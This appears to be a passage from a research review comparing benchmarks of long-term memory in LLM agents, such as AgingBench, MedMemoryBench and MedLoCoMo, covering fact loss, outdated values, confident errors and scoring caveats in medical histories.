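The main experiments used histories of 50 sessions, with about 122,000 tokens per history and ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The simulated user states all the unchanging facts in the first eight sessions, so later checkpoints test how well the agent retains them. At each checkpoint, the harness freezes the memory so that the probes cannot alter it. The agent must reply with only a name or a number, which software compares with the answer key, so scoring does not need an AI judge. A strong model, GPT-6 Sol, answered 99% of the probes correctly when given the whole history, so nearly all of them are answerable.

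| Mechanism | Measure of loss |
|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts missing from the memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in the memory |
| Revision | Share of changed items for which the agent gives a version that is not current |
| Maintenance | Extra share of stored facts missing after a change of model, compared with the same history without the change |

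### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer does not show which step caused it. AgingBench therefore runs the same probes under three conditions, each replacing more of the agent's pipeline with a perfect substitute.

1. *Own pipeline.* The agent works as it normally would. Call its accuracy A₁.
2. *Perfect retrieval.* Whatever the agent searches for, software hands it the records from its own store that contain the right value or a competing one. Call this accuracy A₂.
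3. *Perfect context.* Software hands it the original exchanges that state those values, bypassing the store. Call this accuracy A₃.

Three subtractions then separate the errors:

- Read error = A₂ − A₁
- Write error = A₃ − A₂
- Use error = 1 − A₃

In an invented example, an agent answers 58 of 100 probes correctly with its own pipeline, 74 with perfect retrieval and 96 with perfect context. Its 42 failures then divide into a read error of 16 points, a write error of 22 and a use error of 4. A developer who improved only retrieval could expect to reach 74 at best, because for 22 of the probes the store no longer holds what the agent needs in usable form.

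One of the benchmark's cases shows that the same wrong answer can need different repairs. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank when asked which bank the user's own app works with. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them, but the other three needed the original exchanges to answer correctly. Mem0, for example, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. In a medical record, the same fault would leave a reaction to penicillin on file with no indication of whose it was.

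Zhu and colleagues use the subtractions to identify a likely cause, and don't claim that they divide the error exactly between causes. The use error is a minimum, because it was measured with perfect context, which is unrealistically tidy. When they mixed the right exchanges into the material the agent had been reading, GPT-6 Luna's use error at session 50 rose from 2% to 20% with Mem0, and from 3% to 14% with one of the rewriting memories. With plain retrieval it stayed at 2%.

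### Whether writing or retrieval does more damage

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, argue that retrieval matters most. They combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them, using one model and ten long conversations. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% when a second model re-ranked the search results. The storage method made less difference. Their summary gives a gap of 3 to 8 points, but their detailed results show about 8 points for two search methods and 13 for keyword search. They also count a failure as a retrieval failure when the store never held enough detail to answer, so some of their retrieval failures are write errors.

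Spencer's results suggest the opposite. He checked whether a memory system had stored each fact accurately, then whether the agent correctly answered questions that depended on it. The agent missed 24.2% of questions whose fact the system had distorted or left out, and 1.6% of the rest. This is a correlation, and some facts may be hard both to record and to use. The same model judged both the stored records and the answers, so its mistakes could have inflated the correlation.

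In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of 394 wrong answers from a system that stores both text and images, by correcting one step at a time. They attributed 34% of the errors to retrieving information, 18% to writing it to memory, 10% to updating it and 38% to producing the final answer. Their model had only 4 billion parameters, which probably explains why it so often failed to use evidence it had. In Yuan and colleagues' study, which used a larger model, such failures affected only 4 to 8% of all questions. The share of errors from each step varies between agents, so developers have to run this kind of diagnosis on their own product.

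Garg and colleagues found that storing everything word for word removed summarising errors. But it made retrieval worse when an answer depended on several scattered facts, because nothing in the store linked them.

### What the benchmark found

The table gives the range of losses for six of the ten memory systems across four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A loss of 0.30 is 30 percentage points, and a negative value means the agent kept more facts after the change of model.

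| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.00 | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS (topic summaries and a user profile) | 0.00 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.78 to 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.87 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| SimpleMem (extracted facts, planned searches) | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 0.00 |
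| Self-managed notebook | 0.01 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.50 | −0.21 to 0.18 |
| Consolidating summary | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.16 to 0.59 | 0.04 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.64 |

Plain retrieval never deletes anything, but its accuracy on unchanging facts still fell by about a third over the 50 sessions, and it gave an outdated version for more than half of the items that had changed. The consolidating summary, which keeps the latest session in full and condenses the older ones, rarely gave an outdated value, but with three of the four models it lost at least 88% of the facts that never changed. For the invented patient, plain retrieval would risk returning an old metformin dose, and the consolidating summary would risk losing the penicillin allergy.

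In two of the benchmark's cases, rewriting stored information destroyed a fact. In one, a user named her favourite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the system cut off the end, including that line. In the other, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from the notebook in a single update and left five. When later asked about the brand, it named the favourite of the user's former roommate.

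No memory system had the lowest loss on all four mechanisms with any of the models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, however, the self-managed notebook came close, with losses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.00. It had the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it on the first three mechanisms, and it lost no stored facts when the model changed. The benchmark therefore does not show that every memory design must involve a serious trade-off. The same notebook lost 76% of the facts when GPT-4o-mini kept it, so a design that works with one model can fail with another.

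The revision figures also depend on how often the information changed, which was unusually often. Each changing item went through 24 versions in 50 sessions, because the designers fitted the competing material from 200 sessions into those 50. In separate tests over 200 sessions, plain retrieval gave the current value 97% of the time when an item had 6 versions, 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. A metformin dose that changes once or twice is closer to the 6-version case, while an insulin dose that a patient adjusts every week, or a daily blood pressure reading, is closer to the 30-version case.

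Many of these failures give no warning. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o-mini seldom said that it did not know, and it more often gave another person's value as competing entries accumulated. AgingBench probably exaggerates this, because its instruction to reply with only a name or number discourages the model from saying that it does not know. But Spencer also found that his most accurate memory system gave a specific wrong answer in 124 of the 132 cases it got wrong.

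Short tests can also lead to choosing the wrong system. Spencer used software to write timelines of facts for six fictional users and a language model to turn them into chats and emails. After three weeks of history, a summary with a size limit scored 81.2% and a network of linked facts scored 75.9%. After nine weeks, the summary scored 78.4% and the network 90.4%. The summary had dropped old material to stay within its limit, and its score on the earliest facts fell from 96% to 72%. Six users is a small sample, but the reversal held for all of them when a second model re-scored the answers.

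### Why a better model helps only some agents

Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model reduces errors in stored facts only at the steps the model performs. The table shows the share of unchanging facts that agents answered correctly at session 50.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Self-managed notebook | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
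| Plain retrieval | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Consolidating summary | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In plain retrieval, the model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but a fixed index determines which passages come up, so even a better model cannot use a passage the index doesn't return. The notebook improved so much because the model itself chooses what to record, correct and delete. The consolidating summary stayed poor even though the model writes it too, which suggests that its word limit was too tight for any of the models.

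Garg and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave four memory systems stronger internal models and saw little improvement, and sometimes a decline, because the stronger models wrote wordier records. One of the four, SimpleMem, did improve with newer models in AgingBench. Better answering may account for part of that gain, because in the AgingBench comparison one model both kept the memory and answered from it, while Garg and colleagues always used the same model to answer the questions.

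### Changing the model that keeps the notes

Zhu and colleagues changed only the model that maintains the memory, to isolate its effect. At session 30 they kept the store intact and had a different model do all later writing, while the original model continued to answer the probes. They compared this run with a second run of the same history without the change.

Plain retrieval and most extraction systems barely changed when the model was replaced, because the new model did not alter the old records. Memory systems that rewrite their records moved towards the level the new model reached on its own. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-6 Luna and inherited its notebook, the agent lost 18 percentage points more of the stored facts than it would have without the change. When Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, the agent kept 21 points more.

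An upgrade can also make an agent lose stored facts. When the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating summary from Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts. Although the newer model is better at many things, it also lost far more facts when used on its own with this kind of summary (88%, against 30% for the older model). Switching back to the older model would not restore the deleted notes unless the company had kept a copy. A company planning a model update in a clinical product could run this paired test beforehand on copied or invented histories.

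Changing the model could also cause failures, even if the stored records stay the same. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, argues that a new model may give the same stored note more or less weight than the old one did, and calls the resulting failures *interface volatility*. He offers no experiments, and AgingBench did not test the idea because it kept the same answering model throughout. But part of his argument is purely logical. If the agent has only the note "metformin 2,000 mg", it cannot distinguish a patient who still takes that dose from one who stopped last month, so any reply must be wrong for one of them. Shen concludes that each record needs a source, a date and a mark showing whether something has replaced it.

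How the memory system presents a replaced value also affects accuracy. Spencer asked agents about what had been true earlier. They answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the current record mentioned the old value in a sentence, and 72 of 81 when the store listed each version as a separate dated entry. The separate entries reintroduced outdated values into the model's context.

### Asking for a fact and relying on it

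Most memory tests, including the main experiments of AgingBench, use direct questions such as "Am I allergic to any antibiotics?", which mention the fact the agent needs to look up. An indirect question, such as "Which antibiotic do people usually get for an infected tooth?", depends on the same fact but doesn't mention allergies.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote their probes as tasks. For example, the user asks the agent to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" about the meal plan, instead of asking for the nutritionist's name. The reply counts as correct only if it contains the right name, not a placeholder such as "[name]". Accuracy was lower on these tasks than on the direct questions across the memory systems and scenarios tested, and for retrieval-based systems the gap was already present in the earliest sessions. Agents could still do the tasks when software supplied the relevant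 exchanges, so the new wording alone does not explain most of the gap.

The cause of failure varied with the agent's memory design. Retrieval-based agents had to work out what to search for, and a vague search easily returns too many similar records. Agents with a rewriting memory more often had the fact available but overlooked it while working on the task. In a minority of failures, the agent asked the user for the missing information. Most of the failed replies were drafts that looked complete but left out the name or replaced it with a placeholder or someone else's name.

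Scores on direct questions are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how reliably an agent will use what it has stored. Spencer cites a similar result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks, where agents with near-perfect scores on a standard recall test failed badly when they had to act on what they remembered. The tasks in AgingBench at least refer to the missing fact, and a phrase like "my current nutritionist" gives the agent a cue to look it up. The question about the infected tooth has no such cue, so the drop could be larger in medicine, but neither study measured that.

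### Whether longer context windows remove the problem

If the context window held the patient's whole history, the agent would not need to write or retrieve memories. The evidence for this approach is good for simple facts. In AgingBench, newer models with the full 122,000 tokens in context answered 94 to 97% of questions about unchanging facts, better than with any of the memory systems in the table above. Spencer found that, for short histories, reading the full history matched or beat the memory systems he tested. After nine weeks, neither the full history nor his own layered memory system was clearly better, but the memory system cost about half as much to read.

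Real histories can be much longer. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from ten long-running real conversations, calculated how often a context window would hold every message needed for a good reply. A window of 128,000 tokens was enough for 45.3% of the probes that required memory, and a window of 200,000 was enough for 56.7%. Covering all of them took nearly a million tokens, about as much as some current models can read. The conversations were ordinary chats rather than medical records.

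A model may also fail to combine information even when all the text is in its context. In the 200-session version of AgingBench, which is about 444,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Luna read the full history and answered three questions about items that kept changing.

| Number of versions | Current value | Previous value | How many versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
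| 20 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The model usually found the latest value but could no longer count the changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured form that the harness updates at every session, such as a dose history with one dated row per change. In *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark of how agents update and forget information, most models were likewise less accurate with a long conversation than with the relevant passages placed side by side. One model did slightly better with the long conversation.

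The models in AgingBench's main comparisons were small and inexpensive, and larger models may count better. But the strongest current models also have trouble with long medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on questions like those insurance reviewers ask, such as what happened to a patient over many visits and in what order. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*, by Wisedocs, the company that made the test, gives a record of 150 visits as an example. A response passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%. The best score for completeness alone was 64.8%, and the best for accuracy alone was 98.9%, so the models left out far more than they got wrong. These scores cover only the harder questions, and they do not separate the effect of the record's length from the difficulty of summarizing it.

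## Tests built from fixed patient histories

The memory tests described so far mostly used facts about budgets, software and travel. Medical versions work similarly. Researchers write a patient's history in advance, give it to the agent one session at a time, and ask questions whose answers depend on earlier sessions. Every agent gets the same history and questions, so researchers can compare agents on each one.

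Tests built from fixed patient histories follow the pattern of two non-medical benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, consists of ten generated conversations with an average of 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each. LongMemEval has 500 questions in six categories, including facts that change, and its histories can exceed a million tokens, according to *Memanto* (2026). *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that both benchmarks often mix memory with reasoning, as in LoCoMo questions about what two speakers have in common. Spencer cites an audit that found 99 errors among 1,540 answers in LoCoMo's key.

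### How MedMemoryBench builds a patient

For *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) created profiles of 20 patients with chronic illnesses such as type 2 diabetes and heart failure. They based the profiles on de-identified cases from Ant Afu, a health app run by the Chinese company Ant Group, and used a language model to add details such as family, job and habits.

A model then wrote a year of illness for each patient, which could include misdiagnoses, complications and changes of treatment. The researchers split each year into events and linked them in a graph that records their order and causes. Near the start they planted *trap events*, facts that limit what an agent may safely or sensibly recommend later. These include allergies, past illnesses, money worries and personal preferences. For example, one patient with an insulin pump has a history of sulfonamide allergy. If glimepiride,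 a chemically related diabetes drug, later comes up as an option, the agent has to remember the allergy and judge whether it matters, because the allergy does not automatically rule the drug out.

Two language models played the patient and the physician, acting out the events in about 100 sessions per patient. After each session, the software stored a summary and passed it to the next session to keep the story consistent. A session has about eight turns and 10,000 tokens, so one patient's history comes to roughly a million tokens.

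Other models produced the questions. One searched the sessions for specific, clinically sensitive facts, another wrote questions that could not be answered from general medical knowledge alone, and a third checked that each question had a single answer traceable to the sessions. Thirteen licensed physicians from Ant's medical department checked the courses of illness for plausibility and later reviewed the dialogues and answers.

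Wang and colleagues made a harder version by scattering about 200 distracting sessions through each history. Some are general health questions, such as how to prevent seasonal flu. In the others, the patient asks on behalf of a relative with their own illnesses and medicines, so the agent must not confuse, for example, a father's blood pressure tablets with the patient's.

### Asking questions while the memory grows

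In many memory tests, the agent receives the whole history before answering any questions. MedMemoryBench tests the agent after every ten of the patient's own sessions, and the agent then keeps adding to the same memory. Wang and colleagues call this evaluating while constructing. It matches how people use a health agent, since they ask it questions while their history is still growing.

A question may depend only on sessions the agent has already received. If Q_t is the set of questions asked after session t, and src(q) is the set of facts needed to answer question q, then

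max { session(k) : k ∈ src(q) } ≤ t for every q in Q_t

In words, the latest fact that a question needs must come from session t or earlier.

The 1,939 questions fall into six types.

| Question type | What the agent has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entity exact match | Name a specific fact or value | 400 |
| Temporal location | Say when something happened, or what happened on a given date | 374 |
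| State update | Give the latest state, or describe how it changed | 195 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the options that suit this patient | 398 |
| Inference generation | Give advice that respects this patient's constraints | 381 |
| Multi-hop clinical deduction | Build a causal explanation from three to five stored facts | 191 |

The inference questions most resemble the invented patient's question about her infected tooth. In one, a patient says his knee pain is back and asks whether he can take a painkiller again. He doesn't mention that his doctor stopped his ibuprofen, or that he takes perindopril and spironolactone, which together with ibuprofen can damage the kidneys and raise potassium. One memory system retrieved records of both the old ibuprofen use and the order to stop it, without indicating which was current, and the agent told him that a single 200-milligram dose was acceptable.

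Software scores the exact facts and the multiple-choice questions, and an automated judge scores most of the rest. The judge passes an answer to a deduction question only if it covers at least about three quarters of the expected facts, with their specific values, and links them correctly. For inference questions, general advice fails even when it is medically sound, and the judge passed only 58% of the sampled answers that human annotators accepted. Low scores on deduction and inference questions therefore partly reflect strict marking.

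### Scores with and without distraction

Wang and colleagues tested 13 ways of giving an agent its history, using GPT-5.1 to answer the questions. The average gives each question type equal weight.

| Percentage correct | Average, no distraction | Average, with distraction | Inference, no distraction | Inference, with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue in the context window | 51.6 | 38.8 | 43.6 | 25.6 |
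| Letta | 51.2 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| MemOS | 48.2 | 41.0 | 35.1 | 26.3 |
| A-Mem | 44.8 | 29.3 | 40.6 | 25.5 |
| Embedding retrieval | 42.2 | 40.8 | 29.0 | 24.0 |

Embedding retrieval, the plain retrieval described earlier, trailed the best systems by nine points on clean histories and matched them on cluttered ones. In five repeated runs with distraction, Letta's average had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the gaps between Letta, MemOS and embedding retrieval in the distraction column are weak evidence that one is better than another. The pattern was similar with a different answering model, Qwen3-235B.

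The score for embedding retrieval fell only slightly overall, but it dropped by 8.5 points on deduction questions and rose by 10 on state updates. Irrelevant sessions should not make a patient's current state easier to find, so chance probably explains part of such changes, and differences within a single question type need to be interpreted with caution.

Letta's scores are the most informative for safety. Letta keeps a small block of key information permanently in the context window, so the agent does not have to search for it. With distraction, its scores fell by about 18 points on both exact facts and dates, but by only 3 on inference questions, where the planted constraints matter most. A permanent note of this kind would have kept the invented patient's penicillin allergy in the agent's context in session 30.

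The top row does not show how a model performs with the full history, because Wang and colleagues limited the context window to 128,000 tokens. That is enough for about 12 sessions, so the history no longer fitted from the second checkpoint onwards. With two distracting sessions for every real one, the window would have held only about four of the patient's own, assuming sessions of similar length. The drop from 51.6% to 38.8% may therefore be due more to missing text than to distraction. If the window held the most recent sessions, the top row's high score on histories without distracting sessions also suggests that many probes concern recent events.

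### Memory saturation

Wang and colleagues use the term *memory saturation* for when more memory worsens performance. One cause is interference between similar entries, as in AgingBench. A system may also misjudge what to store in memory when most of what it reads is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in LoCoMo after GPT-5.1 added random everyday topics to each session.

Comparing clean with cluttered histories shows the effect of irrelevant material, which is slightly different from the effect of the history's growth. Comparing early with late checkpoints doesn't isolate growth either, because each checkpoint has new questions and the later ones may be harder. *MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by asking each system 105 early questions whose answers never change, once at the original checkpoint and again after the whole history, including the distracting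 sessions.

| Memory system | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MemOS | −11.5 |
| Embedding retrieval | −11.4 |
| Mem0 | −10.5 |
| MedGraph | −5.7 |
| REMem | −3.8 |
| LightMem | −1.9 |

The first three declines are statistically significant and the other three are not. Only the amount of stored material differed between the two rounds, so this is good evidence that saturation occurs in some designs. It is weaker evidence that the other three designs resist saturation. With 105 questions, MedGraph's decline amounts to about six answers, and the test cannot rule out a true decline as large as Mem0's.

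### Counting confident errors

When a medical agent does not have the information it needs, abstaining is usually safer than guessing. MedMemoryBench measures this with a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers given without abstaining ÷ all wrong answers

Software detects abstention by looking for phrases such as "cannot be determined". The rates ranged from 59.9% for ReMem to 92.1% for HippoRAG-v2, with Letta at 80.0%, so agents usually gave a definite wrong answer when records were missing or unclear.

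The hallucination rate is a poor way to rank systems, because its denominator contains only wrong answers. Suppose one agent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 16 of them confidently, and another gets 60 wrong, 36 of them confidently. The first agent has a higher hallucination rate (80% against 60%) but misleads the patient less than half as often. Similarly, in the real results, Letta and ReMem both make confident errors on about 41% of questions, calculated by multiplying each system's hallucination rate by its share of wrong answers on clean histories for the five question types that have a hallucination rate.

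A separate check covered 87 safety-critical questions about five of the patients. Letta answered 60 correctly, or 69%. It missed 4 of 12 contraindications and 5 of 17 situations where delay could be dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran this check on Letta alone, so it does not show whether other systems are safer.

### MedLoCoMo and questions without an answer

MedMemoryBench has no questions that the record cannot answer, so an agent never earns credit for abstaining. *MedLoCoMo* (Zhang, Wang and Ding, 2026) includes such questions and uses real hospital data from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified records and clinical notes. It favours patients with many admissions and builds histories for 100 of them, with an average of 29.7 admissions over a few years.

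For each admission, a language model turned the discharge summary, scan reports and other entries into a conversation between doctor and patient. A full history averages about 74,500 tokens, one-fourteenth the length of a history in MedMemoryBench. Of the 17,892 questions, half concern a single admission and the rest draw on several. A third of all the questions closely resemble ordinary ones but contain a small change that makes them unanswerable from the record.

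| Percentage | Answered correctly, one admission | Answered correctly, across admissions | Abstained correctly, across admissions | Combined score, across admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 | 91.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 31.3 | 92.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| An agent that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by more than half when a question drew on several admissions. Even the longest history, at about 157,000 tokens, fits in the model's 400,000-token context window, so failed retrieval cannot explain the drop. The model did best on questions about how a condition progressed (45.1%) and worst on questions about how often something recurred (34.1%), which is consistent with the trouble models had counting changes in AgingBench.

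Some of the missed questions may be refusals, however. The judge gives no credit to a reply that only calls an answerable question unanswerable, and the published accuracy does not separate such replies from false ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, answered more cross-admission questions correctly than GPT-5.1 but failed to abstain on 61% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.1's 39.9% could therefore reflect excessive caution as well as an inability to connect admissions. The difference matters because a false answer can harm a patient, while a needless "I can't tell from your record" wastes her time.

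The combined score hides this trade-off. Two thirds of the questions are answerable, so

combined score = ⅔ × accuracy on answerable questions + ⅓ × correct abstention

An agent that always abstained would score 33.3, higher than five of the six specialised medical models tested. The formula also makes improvements look larger than they are. Adding the memory system Mem0 to Gemma3-27B raised its overall score from 40.3 to 57.6, but only about 6 of those 17 points came from better answers. The rest came from more abstention. *MedLoCoMo* warns against reading the score as a measure of overall competence.

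*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) re-used 1,000 of the questions with four open models. Giving a model the most relevant excerpts generally worked better than giving it the whole history. Giving it only the latest admissions worked worst when the evidence was old. A strategy that produced good answers did not necessarily make the model abstain appropriately.

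### Why scores differ so much between tests

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue*, built MediLongChat from 80 invented patients with about 18 consultations each. To answer its questions, an agent must recall facts from one consultation, find links between several, and make a diagnosis that depends on the patient's history. In one example, a patient who has had breast cancer reports a persistent headache and blurred vision. An agent that forgets the cancer might diagnose migraine and miss the possibility that the cancer has spread to the brain.

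In MediLongChat, five older models had F1 scores between 16 and 24 on questions that link consultations, but scored between 80% and 84% on multiple-choice diagnoses. The two scores can't be compared directly, because F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and so heavily penalises long or reworded answers. On the single-admission questions in *MedLoCoMo*, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of only 28.2, although a judge marked 88.4% of its answers correct. The low F1 scores in MediLongChat therefore don't show that the models got most of the questions wrong.

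Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCache*, reported much higher scores on records from the same hospital database. Human experts drafted 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 patients, whose records span 5.8 years on average. With the open model Qwen 3.6-35B, the best existing memory system answered 91.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 70.5% with the raw records in its context window and 38.1% with Mem0. For nearly every system, the most common errors involved outdated evidence. For example, when asked for a patient's most recent clotting time, three systems gave an earlier result from the same admission, 102.8 seconds instead of 38.6.

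A score on one of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing the question format. Comparing systems within one test is more useful, though the results still depend on the task. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) contains 6,271 questions about 385 patients. The memory systems Mem0 and A-Mem scored 51 to 56% on it, compared with 63 to 71% for reading the full history. But for looking up laboratory values, a plain table with one row per visit scored 89 to 92%, compared with 78 to 84% for the full history. Even with the full history, scores were only 26 to 47% for classifying how a value had changed over several visits.

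### Newer models and errors in the answer key

GPT-5.1 answered the questions in most of the results above, and newer models have since overtaken it. MedGraph partly updates these results. Zhang and colleagues re-ran MedMemoryBench with distraction on its first ten patients and 967 questions, using the newer GPT-6 Luna to build the memories, but GPT-5.1 still answered the questions.

MedGraph, their own memory system, extracts dated facts from each session, records whom each fact concerns, and links successive values of the same drug or measurement in a chain. It also adds a patient profile to every question, listing every recorded allergy, contraindication and drug interaction. MedGraph averaged 51.9%, compared with 41.4% for embedding retrieval, the best of the five existing systems.

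Some of the older systems also scored higher with the newer model. LightMem rose from 27.3% in the original study to 37.1%, and Mem0 rose from 35.8% to 40.3%, but MemOS fell from 41.0% to 39.1%. The comparison is rough because the judge and the number of patients also changed. However, the score for embedding retrieval, which uses no model to build its memory, barely changed. The ten patients are therefore probably about as hard as the full twenty.

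Zhang and colleagues also examined 150 wrong answers from the five existing systems. In 108 cases, the evidence given to the model included health facts about someone other than the patient, but confusion between people seems to have caused only some of those errors. When the researchers switched off MedGraph's filter for other people's facts, such facts appeared in the evidence for 58% of questions, yet average accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so they evidently didn't affect the answer most of the time.

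The results on safety facts are more worrying. On 89 questions that depended on a known drug or allergen to avoid, the existing systems failed to supply the warning in 38 to 81% of cases, and MedGraph failed in 1%. But on a wider set of 180 safety-dependent questions, MedGraph answered only 60% correctly. Giving the model the warning helps, but it does not ensure a correct answer.

The benchmark itself causes some of the remaining errors. When Zhang and colleagues checked 40 of MedGraph's answers that had been marked wrong, the reference answer or the judge was at fault in 15. For four of the five other systems, the number was 8 or 9 out of 40. If these small samples are representative, MedMemoryBench wrongly fails an agent on between one in eight and one in six questions, despite the physicians' checks. Zhang and colleagues have an interest in finding that their system's errors were not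 real, so someone else should repeat the check. They also found that the released test software rebuilt REMem's memory at each checkpoint from only the latest ten visits, which may have affected the scores first published for that system.

It is uncertain how much the strongest current models would improve these results. Judging by AgingBench, the older medical scores probably understate agents that read the whole history or manage their own notes more than they understate agents that use plain retrieval. Long medical records remain difficult, though, since even the best model in the Artificial Analysis test failed most of the hard questions about them.

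### What a fixed history leaves out

Language models wrote the conversations in MedMemoryBench, *MedLoCoMo*, MediLongChat and *ClinTraceBench*. Generated patients tend to state facts more clearly and completely than real ones, who forget, contradict themselves and leave things out. The conversations in *MedLoCoMo* are also based on discharge summaries, in which a clinician has already selected what mattered. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the records themselves, but records differ from the messages a patient would type into a phone.

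Generated data can also contain unintended clues. Each session in MedMemoryBench has a header showing whether it concerns the patient, a relative or a general question, and only the distracting sessions lack a date. A memory system could avoid most of the distraction by learning to discard undated sessions. This shortcut would not work in a real app, where every message has a date.

The number of patients limits the conclusions more than the number of questions does. MedMemoryBench has nearly 2,000 questions but only 20 patients, two for each group of diseases. Letta's accuracy varied far more between disease groups than between repeated runs, from 43% for chronic kidney disease to 76.5% for muscle and bone disorders. A different set of 20 patients could therefore change the averages noticeably. *MedLoCoMo* has more patients, but few people go into hospital 30 times in a few years, and those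 who do are sicker than most users of a health app. *MedLoCoMo*, *ClinTraceBench* and the test by Chan and colleagues all draw on the same hospital database, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate populations.

A test with a fixed history also doesn't let the agent ask for information it lacks, such as the invented patient's allergies. In MedMemoryBench, a reply that only asks for missing information counts as wrong, because the reference answer is written as if the agent already has that information.

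Most importantly, the agent's advice never affects what happens next. A different model plays the physician in the recorded sessions, and the agent under test only reads them and answers probes. If the agent told the invented patient in session 12 to stay on 2,000 milligrams of metformin, session 13 would continue as if she had followed her doctor and taken 1,000. The test could mark the answer wrong, but it could not show whether she took the higher dose, whether a blood test revealed the problem, or whether the agent corrected itself at the next visit. Measuring these outcomes requires later sessions that depend on the agent's replies, but then different agents no longer face the same history.

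## Tests in which the agent manages a patient over several visits

An agent that conducts the visits has to remember earlier ones and choose what to ask, what to recommend and what to check next time. Researchers have tested agents in this role with patient actors over three visits, with simulated patients over 90 days, and with twelve simulated patients at once in an emergency department. The tests differ most in whether the agent's decisions affect what happens to the patient afterwards.

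### What care requires beyond recall

Lin and colleagues suggest ways to check each of the four parts of their framework. The table applies one check per part to the invented patient with diabetes.

| | What it requires | A behaviour to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Established facts stay the same across sessions unless someone revises them | In session 30, the agent takes the penicillin allergy into account and uses the 1,000-milligram dose |
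| Continuity | The agent keeps track of unresolved concerns and long-term goals | She mentioned numb feet last month, and the agent asks about them although she has not brought them up again |
| Adaptation | Advice changes when her circumstances do, but not with every fluctuation | The agent reconsiders the plan after three weeks of high blood sugar, but not after one high reading |
| Agency | The patient can question or overrule the agent, and this affects later sessions | She asks it to stop suggesting diets, and it still respects this two months later |

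Questions about a fixed history test coherence well, but they are a poor test of continuity, because a question about numb feet reminds the agent of a symptom it should have raised itself. A test of continuity therefore has to let the agent run the visit. A test of agency also needs a patient who objects to something and then comes back for another visit.

Some of the suggested checks are hard to score, such as whether the patient relies on the agent less over time while her health holds steady or improves. Fewer messages could mean she has grown more confident or has given up on the app. The requirements can also conflict. Lin and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on coherence can turn a tentative assumption into a lasting false belief, while too much adaptation breaks up the patient's story. They drew the framework from about 40 earlier studies and did not score any agent with it.

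### AMIE and 21 physicians over three visits

Medical schools often examine students by having them interview a patient actor while examiners score the encounter. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) extended this format to three visits per patient. They compared AMIE, a research agent from Google, with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India.

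Clinicians wrote 100 scenarios, 20 in each of five areas of medicine. In half of them the patient gives inconsistent information, has several illnesses, or both. The same actor played a scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. All conversations were by text chat. Visits were at least 24 hours apart, usually about two days, although the scenario might place them weeks apart. The physicians could take notes and reread the transcripts of earlier visits.

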